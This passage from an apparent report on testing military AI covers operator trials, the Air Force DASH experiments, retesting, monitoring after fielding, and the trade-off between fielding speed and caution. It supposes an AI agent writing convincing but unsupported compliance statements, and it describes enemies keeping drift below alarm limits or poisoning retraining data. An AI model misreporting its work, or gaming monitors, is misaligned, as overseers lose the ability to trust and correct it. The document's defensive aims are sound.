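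The drone researchers measured workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on burdens such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. They gave it after each session because reading advice is also work. A low score is ambiguous because an analyst who has stopped checking the model will also report an easy shift. The brigade could add an objective measure, such as how quickly analysts answer the radio while they search.

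Satellite trackers on vehicles can provide the true positions against which to check a system's vehicle locations. Experts should grade plans without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, and a plan that arrives after the deadline should count as a failure.

The brigade also has to measure two opposite errors. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose the model gives two crews 200 pieces of advice each, 150 right and 50 wrong:

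| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 150 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 75% |
| Crew B | 110 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 75% |

The crews have the same score but need opposite remedies. Crew A accepts everything and needs practice in spotting the model's mistakes. Crew B meets the brigade's requirement to reject at least 80 per cent of false marks, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the good advice. It may need to see evidence of when the model is reliable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an extreme case of under-reliance in an earlier DARPA test, in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

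An analyst who accepts correct advice might have reached the same answer anyway. To check, the brigade could ask analysts for their own answer first on some of the footage, then show them the model's answer and record who changes their mind. It shouldn't do this with all the footage, because committing to an answer makes people think harder than they would on a normal shift.

The trial also needs a realistic rate of errors. People who see a mistake in every fourth piece of advice will stay alert, but they may stop checking if only one in 50 is wrong. At that rate, the brigade would need 2,500 pieces of advice to see how analysts respond to 50 mistakes. Each of the 24 analysts would review about 104 pieces, which is feasible in a long shift.

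Suppose the analysts alone get 80 per cent right, the model alone 86, and the two together 84. The analysts do better with the model, but the combination is less accurate than the model alone. The brigade might still keep the analysts, because a person has to be responsible for what reaches the artillery, or because analysts catch the rare errors that would kill civilians. To check the second reason, testers need to score serious errors separately.

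### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-publicised comparisons of military staff with and without AI. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside the battle managers who will try them. The first three experiments, in 2025, each covered one planning step. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined the three steps.

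| Experiment | Task | People without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Deciding what actions are possible against a target | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | Generating complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
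| MASH | All three | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six, by one captain's account |

In DASH-1, battle managers first worked through a scenario without machine help, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because the unaided scenario came first, practice may explain part of the gain in speed, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. The tools' error rate was about the same as the humans'.

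Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software in DASH-2 produced about 400 times as many plans per second as people did. But Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said that some of the software's plans wouldn't work. One kind of error was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both can be true, because people under pressure also write plans that don't work.

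A mistake about cloud is easy to overlook, so someone must check every plan. If an officer takes two minutes per plan, checking the ten AI plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, checking one supplier's output would take more than 50 hours. A commander needs only a few good options, so the better measure is the time it takes to produce a plan and have a qualified person check it. DASH-1's measure, the decision time of people and machine together, came closer to this.

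*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the DASH-3 figures of 97 and 48 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, whose developers had reformatted all the briefing data so the software could read it. The staff had about 20 pages to absorb, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

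A score's reliability also depends on the number of plans tested. If the best tool had produced 33 plans and 32 were viable, it would have scored 97 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent, which is still far better than 48. The organisers added weather effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them, so DASH-3 was a weak test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described.

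Its headline comparison is between people alone and AI alone. One participant called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests people would improve them, but people might also approve the bad 3 per cent. None of the headline figures measures how often staff accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one. Researchers collected workload data in DASH-2, but Henley gives no figures.

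Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports that the claim of five or six taskings for MASH comes from a captain who compared the crew's output with its output a week earlier. By then the crew had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund described only "initial trends" because analysis was still under way. Accuracy matters more when the tools are joined. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and none corrects another's errors, the final plan is right 73 per cent of the time.

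*Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) lists another DASH as tentatively scheduled for 13 to 23 July 2026. The Air Force announced the end of its latest DASH on 8 September (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, 2026). Software compared runs with and without the suppliers' tools in real time. The research lead said a well-designed team of people and machines frees up operators' mental capacity, but *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no measurements.

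DASH is an inexpensive way to find out which tools deserve more work, but using its numbers to decide whether to field a tool would be a mistake. Its officials have been open about many of its limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, favoured starting with narrow uses in which operators can still recognise a sensible answer. An operator trial can check whether they can do so in practice.

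### How each kind of testing goes wrong

Automated testing fails when engineers raise the score without improving the system. The brigade requires a warning when the drone's camera fails, and the easiest failure to simulate is a black picture. If the pipeline tests mostly black pictures, engineers can raise the score from 80 to 99 per cent by adding a warning for them, but the drone will still give no warning when there is mud on its lens.

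Staff may also watch the dashboard and stop looking at the tests behind it. Suppose the harness skips any frame that takes too long to process, and falling snow slows processing. The skipped frames contain 400 of the 5,000 vehicles. The model finds 4,278 of the other 4,600, or 93 per cent, so the dashboard shows green. If the model would have found only 200 of the skipped vehicles, its recall across all 5,000 is 89.6 per cent, below the threshold of 92 per cent.

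The brigade can guard against this by occasionally submitting a version it knows to be bad and checking that the pipeline stops it. It can also have someone inspect a random sample of the runs that passed. If the sample contained 59 runs and all were sound, the zero-failure formula would support a claim that fewer than 5 per cent of the passes hide a problem.

Manual testing has the opposite faults. Experts tend to try the cases they remember, so ten artillery officers may all test the same ambush and never test the system in fog. They also get tired and can disagree about what counts as a pass, as the planners who marked MA-Bench items did. Testers can also become too close to the developers. In MASH, the developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but operators who helped to shape it may be reluctant to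 fail it, so a different crew should make the final decision on whether it passes.

Faults that people find by hand can also be impossible to reproduce. If a clinician reports that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose without recording the prompt, model version and settings, engineers can't tell whether they have fixed the fault. With that record, they can add the case to the automated tests and run it on every later version.

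## Retesting after updates and monitoring in service

Elliott (2022), in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, gave three reasons for testing systems in service: developers keep updating the software, data drift lowers performance, and adversaries adapt to a system's weaknesses. Data drift is distribution shift that develops during use, for example when a model tested in autumn is first used in snow. Elliott, who led testing at the CDAO at the time, said the office was still researching how to equip fielded systems for monitoring and when to intervene.

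Programmes have to budget for this work. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that programmes usually cut or close their test teams and tools after fielding, but that those using machine learning will have to keep them.

### What should trigger a retest

The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, but it leaves the choice of criteria to them. For its drone, its planners' language model and its search-planning agent, the brigade might use this list:

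| What changes | Example | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retrains the drone's model on woodland footage | All automated image tests, and the red team's attacks |
| Data | The agent starts reading another brigade's patrol reports | Tasks that use those reports, including planted false ones |
| Prompt | Someone adds "be brief" to the language model's standing instructions | The whole mission benchmark, since omissions may rise |
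| Tool | The weather service switches from metres per second to knots | Every task that uses the forecast |
| Sensor | The drone gets a lens with a wider view | Recall on new footage, then live flights |
| Mission | The brigade moves from farmland to a town | A full test in the new conditions, and a new legal review |
| Threat | The enemy adopts a new kind of netting | A field trial against that netting |

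A new mission or threat doesn't change the software, so there is no release to trigger the test pipeline. Someone has to report the change, perhaps the operations officer for missions and the intelligence chief for threats. The CDAO toolkit also includes a question about whether a team will watch for new technologies that could let people use the system outside its intended scope.

Suppliers can change a hosted language model without telling its users. The brigade's contract should lock the model version and require notice of changes. The pipeline could also run 50 saved questions every morning to catch unannounced changes. Agents also need scheduled tests because their memory changes with use.

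For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense directive requires tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new operating states. For example, a weapon might have five states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval, attacking and returning. If an update adds loitering near a target, testers must examine that new state. Another update might add no state but let the weapon go straight from tracking to attacking, which is far more dangerous because it skips the wait for approval. Under the directive, changing which moves between states are allowed may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

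### Choosing between a regression suite and a full test

A regression suite is a set of tests that an earlier version passed and that testers rerun to check that an update hasn't broken anything. The brigade's suite takes one night, while a full test with analysts, a red team and live flights takes three weeks.

The assurance case is a better guide to which retest the brigade needs than the number of lines of code that changed, because testers can look up which claims depend on the changed part. Suppose the supplier makes the boxes on the analyst's screen thinner. The model's recall can't change, so another night of image tests would be unnecessary. But the claim that analysts reject at least 80 per cent of false marks depends on what they see, so renewing it requires a trial with analysts.

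If the supplier updates the model every week, the brigade can't fully test each version, since three more would arrive before the test ended. The guidebook says that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past". One workable compromise is to fully test one version each quarter and run the regression suite on the versions in between, with an earlier full test if a trigger occurs.

Testers should compare each new version with the last fully tested version as well as with its immediate predecessor. If ten updates each lowered recall by 0.4 points, every drop could fall within the margin of error, but the total loss would be four points.

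The suite also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn about the footage from the scores. The CDAO advises testers to save data for future use, partly because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong. The brigade could keep a fixed core of footage for comparing versions and replace the rest every few months, adding cases that the drone got wrong in the field.

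### Comparing two versions on the same images

Suppose the old and new versions of the drone's model each judge whether 2,000 images show an armoured vehicle:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,780 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 130 |

Accuracy falls from 92 to 90.5 per cent. A drop of 1.5 points could look like chance, and a test that treated the results as two separate samples would support that view, with a *p*-value of about 0.09. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good.)

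That test wastes information, because both versions saw the same images. McNemar's test uses only the 90 images on which exactly one version was right. If the versions were equally good, each of those images would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the expected split would be 45 to 45. With *b* images newly wrong and *c* newly right, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² ÷ 90 = 10

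which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. The new version is almost certainly worse on images like these. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so the brigade should take one frame from each of 2,000 clips.

Someone has to look at the 60 images to judge whether the drop matters, because the test doesn't show this. If 41 of them show vehicles under netting, the update has damaged the ability that the brigade needs most. If the images are spread evenly across conditions, the brigade might accept the loss in exchange for a model that runs twice as fast.

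An update can also change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If 300 answers became wrong and 300 became right, the statistic would be zero, even though the answers had changed on 30 per cent of the images. Analysts who had learned where the old version fails would have to learn the new version's weaknesses.

### Releasing a version and rolling it back

When the supplier delivers a version, the pipeline should first enter it in a model registry, a database that gives each version a permanent identifier and records its parameters, training data, settings and test results. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023) recommends giving each model an "evaluation card" that describes the test methods and conditions and tracks the results. Testers update the card whenever the model or its data changes, including after fielding.

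A workflow tool, such as the one in RAVEN, then runs the tests and applies the gates. The deployment tool should install only versions with a passing record in the registry. If a new version fails a gate at this stage, the units keep the old one.

A version that passes still shouldn't go to everyone at once. The brigade could first run it in shadow mode, where it processes live video but analysts see only the old version's marks. The brigade could then give the new version to one company for a week. If false marks there rise to 11 an hour, above the limit of six, the deployment tool restores the old version. The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to support such safeguards, including automated alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

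Rollback can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The old version may not accept video from a camera the brigade fitted last month, or it may contain a security hole that the update closed. If the software is an agent, the old version may use notes the faulty version wrote. The registry therefore has to store the whole configuration, and the brigade should practise restoring it. The old version's good results may also date from summer, so testers should run it on recent footage before the brigade needs it.

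If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, the directive also requires reviewers to verify before fielding that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Software on a military network also needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of its security risks. If every weekly version needed a new application, approval could take longer than the version stayed in use. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, supports continuous authorisation instead. Pipelines produce machine-readable evidence, such as lists of components, build records and security scans, and authorising officials accept it without repeating the assessments. The Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* likewise recommends that testing and certification organisations reuse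 one another's results.

The instruction also requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to make testers accept validated automated results as operational evidence if they have "sufficient operational fidelity", but it doesn't define how much is sufficient. For the brigade, an overnight run on real footage from its own area could reasonably count as operational evidence of recall, but it would be hard to justify as evidence of how analysts behave.

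A model can be secure and still miss half of the enemy's tanks, so the deployment tool should require records of both security approval and performance testing. The Pentagon is piloting AI agents that automate parts of the authorisation process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. These agents could save staff a lot of typing, but an agent that misreads a log can still write a convincing compliance statement, so each statement should link to the test record that supports it.

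Human review will remain the slowest part of some releases. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

### Monitoring when true answers are scarce

The Department of War instruction requires continuous monitoring of each AI capability's performance benchmarks during operation, but three of the ten projects in GAO's survey were unsure whether they would have such monitoring. In a laboratory, monitoring would mean comparing outputs with labels, but nobody labels the video in the field, and the brigade may never learn whether a mark under distant trees was a tank.

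Software can at least check whether the inputs still resemble the test data. For the drone, it might track brightness, blur, height, terrain and snow cover. Over thousands of frames, nearly every difference is statistically significant, so the alarm should depend on the size of the difference. If the brigade has recall figures for each condition, it can also estimate the effect. Suppose recall is 96 per cent on dry ground, 94 on mud and 80 on snow. The test set was 50 per cent dry, 30 per cent muddy and 20 per cent snowy, but in January half of the frames show snow and only a fifth show dry ground:

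- Autumn: 0.50 × 96 + 0.30 × 94 + 0.20 × 80 = 92.2 per cent
- January: 0.20 × 96 + 0.30 × 94 + 0.50 × 80 = 87.4 per cent

Without labelling any new frames, the brigade would know that the model had probably fallen below its 92 per cent threshold. The estimate fails if the January frames also include something that the test set lacked, such as white-painted tanks.

Output drift is a change in what the model produces, such as the number of marks per hour, the mix of vehicle types or the average confidence. It is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because if marks double overnight, the model may have started mistakenly marking tractors, or an enemy battalion may have arrived. Steady confidence doesn't mean the model is accurate, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program showed. The share of marks that analysts reject is more informative, as long as the analysts are still checking.

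Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs does not detect when the correct output for the same input changes. Suppose the enemy starts to carry rocket launchers in ordinary farm trucks. The images and the model's outputs look the same as before, but many of the outputs are now wrong.

### Auditing 200 outputs a week

To find errors of that kind, people have to check some of the outputs. Each week the brigade's software could pick 200 half-minute clips at random, and two experts could decide whether the model was right about each, using any other intelligence they have. In testing, the model was wrong on 4 per cent of clips, so the experts should expect about eight errors a week. The standard deviation is

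√(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 2.8

so anything from five to eleven errors is unremarkable. The brigade has to choose how many errors should raise an alarm:

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm each week | Average time between false alarms | Weekly chance of detection if the rate doubles to 8% | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 errors | 6.0% | 17 weeks | 82% | 1.2 weeks |
| 15 errors | 1.5% | 66 weeks | 64% | 1.6 weeks |
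| 17 errors | 0.3% | 330 weeks | 43% | 2.3 weeks |

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, and the expected delay is one divided by the weekly chance of detection. A limit of 15 looks sensible for the brigade, which would get a false alarm about once every 15 months and usually notice a doubling within two audits. A headquarters that monitored 30 such systems with the same limit would get a false alarm about every two weeks, and might prefer a limit of 17.

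Small increases take much longer to find. If the error rate rose from 4 to 5 per cent, it would take 13 weeks on average for a single weekly audit to find 15 or more errors. The brigade should therefore also check the running total. Over 12 weeks, a rate of 5 per cent would produce about 120 errors instead of the expected 96, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

This audit mostly measures false marks. If one clip in 100 contains an armoured vehicle and the model misses 8 per cent of them, a weekly sample of 200 random clips will contain a missed vehicle only about one week in six. To monitor recall, the brigade could fly the drone over its own vehicles, whose positions it knows, and count how many the model finds.

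The sample also has to be random. If the experts checked only the clips that analysts had complained about, they would find far more errors than usual and could not estimate the overall error rate. After an alarm, the experts should investigate, starting by sorting the errors by place, weather and version. If fifteen errors all came from one drone with a cracked lens, the lens should be replaced.

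### Why monitoring is harder in war

Commercial developers can often collect logs from every user within minutes, but a unit under jamming may have no link for weeks. Three of the brigade's drones might still run version 6 when the rest have moved to version 8, so results have to record the version, or averaging could hide a fault in one of them. A disconnected company could check 20 clips a week, but it would take ten weeks to reach 200, and the expected delay in noticing a doubled error rate would grow from about 11 days to nearly four months. The unit therefore needs other protection, such as a small set of labelled footage on its own computer for testing the system before each mission. It also needs the previous version stored on the drone, since it can't download a copy if the update fails.

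As with classified test images, the supplier's engineers may lack permission to see classified logs. The brigade could instead release counts of errors, for example 14 in snow and two on dry ground. A security officer would have to clear even these counts, because the number of clips from a valley shows how often the drone flew there.

Battle damage reports arrive late and cover a biased sample. If they take six weeks, a fault that the brigade would otherwise notice in under two weeks could go unnoticed for nearly eight. They also describe only the targets that somebody attacked, which leaves out the marks that analysts rejected and the tanks that the model missed. A report may also come from someone watching the same blurred video that misled the model.

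An enemy can also cause the drift. If enemy crews notice that the artillery never fires at vehicles beside haystacks, they will park beside haystacks. The error rate will then rise where the targets are, while brightness and terrain stay the same. An enemy who knew the alarm limits could change camouflage gradually to stay below them, or set out hundreds of decoys to force a rollback to a version that is easier to fool.

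Automatic retraining would make this worse. If the pipeline trained each new version on the latest footage without review, the enemy could choose some of the training data. A person should approve new training footage, and the red team should investigate unexplained drift before the engineers attribute it to bad weather. Random audits are harder to evade than fixed limits on brightness or marks per hour, because the enemy can't know which clips the experts will check.

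### Giving evidence an expiry date

Neither the Department of Defense manual nor Directive 3000.09 sets an expiry date for test evidence. Both rely on monitoring to show when a system needs more testing, but monitoring can miss a slow change, especially in a unit without a communications link. An expiry date would require someone to decide whether to renew the evidence even if monitoring shows no change.

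The expiry date for test evidence should depend on the claim it supports. In the brigade's overnight test, the lower end of the margin of error for overall recall was 93 per cent, one point above the threshold. If earlier versions lost about a quarter of a point a month in service, that evidence would be valid for four months. The red team's results might be valid only until the enemy changes its camouflage, perhaps in six weeks. Evidence from thousands of successful "off" commands could remain valid for a year if the software and the radio stay the same. Any trigger on the brigade's list would make the affected evidence expire early.

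A fixed expiry date can force a unit to spend scarce range time retesting a system that works, and a brigade in combat may be unable to hold a trial at all. Officers may also trust a result until its last day because the date makes it look safe. So expiry shouldn't switch the drone off. The commander could renew the claim with a quick test on recent footage, limit the drone to conditions where the evidence is still current, or sign an extension that lists what hasn't been retested.

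## Judging the evidence and deciding to field

A commander who has to decide whether to field a system will rarely read the raw test data, and may get only a summary from someone who hopes the answer is yes. Suppose the supplier of the brigade's drone sends this one in October:

> The detection model achieved 97 per cent accuracy in 1,200 trials, with no safety-critical failures. It is ready for winter operations.

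### Seven questions for a test report

The commander's staff put seven questions to the report and look for the answers in its appendices:

| Question | What the staff find | Consequence for the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the testers use? | Version 8 | The brigade would receive version 9 |
| In which conditions? | A dry range, by day, in May and June | There is no evidence about snow or mud |
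| How many trials were independent? | 40 sorties, each past the same 30 vehicles | The evidence is worth far fewer than 1,200 trials |
| Who ran them? | The supplier's engineers flew the drone and scored the results | Nobody independent checked the scores |
| What failed? | 36 missed vehicles, and eight further sorties that the supplier left out because the video link dropped | The headline figure omits a common failure |
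| What did nobody test? | Netting, jamming and the brigade's own analysts | The largest risks are unknown |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | No name | The decision has no owner yet |

The eight missing sorties change the result most. The model found 1,164 of 1,200 vehicles on the sorties that the supplier counted. The other eight sorties passed 240 more vehicles, and the analyst saw none of them. Over all 48 sorties, the share of vehicles found was

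1,164 ÷ 1,440 = 81 per cent

The report should give figures both with and without radio faults. The supplier could fairly argue that a faulty radio isn't the model's fault, but the artillery gets no location whether the radio or the model fails.

"No safety-critical failures" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. By the zero-failure formula, 40 sorties without a failure show only that such failures happen on fewer than about 7 per cent of sorties. If the brigade flies 20 sorties a week, a rate just under that limit would mean more than one serious failure a week. The staff should also ask what the supplier counted as safety-critical. They should ask how many false marks the model made too, because "accuracy" here covers only the vehicles it found. CNAS cautions that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

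An accurate summary would be that version 8, operated by the supplier's crew, found 97 per cent of uncovered vehicles on a dry range by day, in the five sorties out of six when the video link worked. That is still promising, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform in winter.

Finally, whoever accepts the risk of fielding the system should have the authority to refuse, should answer for the consequences, and should sign a list of what nobody has tested. The supplier can't accept the risk on the brigade's behalf.

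### Choices between yes and no

The commander could approve the drone for a narrower use, such as searches by day over dry ground. This works only if crews can tell when they have left those conditions and then have another way to search. In a snowy winter, this limit might have the same effect as refusing approval.

Staged fielding would put the drone in one company first. Suppose that company flies 60 sorties in three weeks, and the brigade agrees beforehand to stop if the video link fails more than five times. If the link still fails on one sortie in six, the brigade should expect ten failures, and the drone would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. But three weeks with one company provide little evidence about other terrain.

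To monitor the model more closely, a second analyst could check every mark during the first month. That would catch many false marks but few of the vehicles the model missed, and it would take analysts away from other work.

The commander could also set a time limit, so that the approval lapses on 1 March unless someone renews it. For this drone, the commander should probably combine all four restrictions. One company would use it by day over dry ground, with a second analyst, until March, while testers fly the missing winter trials. Refusing approval is better when a failure would be catastrophic and no restriction could contain it.

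Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the department must now notify Congress within 30 days of granting such a waiver and give its reasons and the expected duration. The law doesn't require another notice if the department extends the waiver, so a temporary exception could last for years without prompting Congress to look at it again. Basumallik and colleagues propose closing that gap.

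### The 30-day target and the waiver board

The Department of War strategy of January 2026 told the CDAO to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and can waive any requirement that isn't in legislation. Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he called barriers in testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

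Some operational and live-fire testing is required by law, and the board can't waive it. But the test manuals are department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of what they require. The under secretary who runs the board also supervises the CDAO and the developmental test directorate. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. A pipeline can run a mission benchmark overnight, and experts can calibrate the automated grader in a week or two. A trial with operators is harder to fit in. If a full test takes three weeks, as it does for the brigade's drone, only nine days remain for security approval and for fixing the problems found in the test.

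The department also has more models to test than before. In May it agreed with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. If half of them released a new model every three months, testers would have 16 to evaluate each year, or about one every three weeks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match.

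### Whether speed saves lives

The case for fielding quickly starts with the harm that delay causes. A unit without a useful drone this winter will lose people the drone could have saved. The department is also slow, and an adversary can change its tactics many times before a new system arrives. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports GAO's finding that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019.

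Supporters of fast fielding also argue that developers learn more from use in the field than from tests. The January strategy calls for getting AI to operators, collecting their feedback "within days not years", and sending updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Maven's history gives this argument some support, since the war in Ukraine exposed gaps in its models that companies fixed overnight.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed. But they argue that operators stop trusting a model when it fails in ways nobody warned them about, and then work around it. Maven's first users in Somalia, for example, disconnected it. Rushing the evaluation can therefore defeat the purpose of fielding the model early. Some of the article's other evidence is weaker. The high rates of invented answers it cites come from a 2025 benchmark, and newer models do better.

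The article also says that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's seven leading projects and said nothing about their status. The June announcement of Agent Network may be a partial exception, although that was a launch rather than a demonstration with results.

A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose the drone would save *b* lives a month and proper winter trials would take *t* months. Let *p* be the probability that the drone has a deadly fault, *d* the chance that the trials would find it, and *h* the number of people the fault would kill before units noticed it themselves. Testing first saves more lives if

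*p* × *d* × *h* > *b* × *t*

Suppose the drone saves one life a month, the trials take two months, the probability of a fault is 20 per cent, and the trials would find three faults in four. During the trials, two people would die whom the drone would have saved. The trials have a 15 per cent chance of finding a fault (0.20 × 0.75), so testing first is better only if the fault would kill more than 2 ÷ 0.15, or about 13 people. A fault that kills two people a month would have to go unnoticed for nearly seven months to kill that many.

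These numbers are invented, and a real commander would have to guess most of them. But the calculation shows how much depends on whether users would notice the fault. If a drone crashes on take-off, users will notice on the first day, and engineers may learn more from a few flights with a unit than from a month of simulation. A model that mistakes farm trucks for rocket launchers could go on doing so for months, because nobody may check what the artillery hit. Omissions in a language model's briefs can go unnoticed in the same way. Early fielding is therefore easier to defend when users would notice the fault quickly and it would do limited harm.

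GAO recommends involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' feedback throughout, which should speed up delivery without reducing the amount of testing. In December 2025, the department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also suggests that requiring mature technologies could help the department deliver faster.

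### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 to replace the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

The White House memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but it also requires them to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It sets no one-month deadline for deploying new models. The 30-day target, which Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy.

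Two of its definitions are useful for reading test reports. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. The supplier's 40 sorties in May and June are some evidence of reliability but no evidence of robustness.

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The deadline was 3 October. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified, so the public may never see them all. The memorandum also orders a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.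 Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to lead assurance and directs no funding to it. The criticism is mostly fair, because writing standard test methods is a much smaller job than making sure every system passes the tests.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was the largest public example of AI-assisted targeting at speed. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Pentagon data, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

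Test results matter more as targeting gets faster, because people have less time to check each target. If 20 teams had shared the first day's 1,000 targets and worked around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. Manson's book gives a later figure of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave the same teams under six minutes per target. Protection against mistakes then has to depend more on knowing beforehand where the system fails.

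The figures cover targets and strikes but not errors, so they can't settle whether Maven's testing was adequate. Supporters of speed can still point out that nine years of field use made this tempo possible. To judge the testing, an investigator would need to know what share of proposed targets were wrong, how many of those the reviewers rejected, and how old the underlying intelligence was. The age of the intelligence may have mattered most at the school in Minab, if the accounts of outdated coordinates are right.

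### The 2025 cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, to get independent assessments of new weapons. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and told it to end its contractor support within seven days. The official reasons, given in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of good systems, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

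GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026, still 64 per cent below the original number. Counts of the people actually working there differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

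The recovery has been uneven. The cyber unit has nine of its former ten posts, but the land warfare unit has only five of its former 19. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

| | Before the order | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

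The list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years before it fell to 173. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but concludes that they reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract stopped. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office lacks expertise in electronic warfare, which is a problem because many drones depend on radio links that an enemy will jam.

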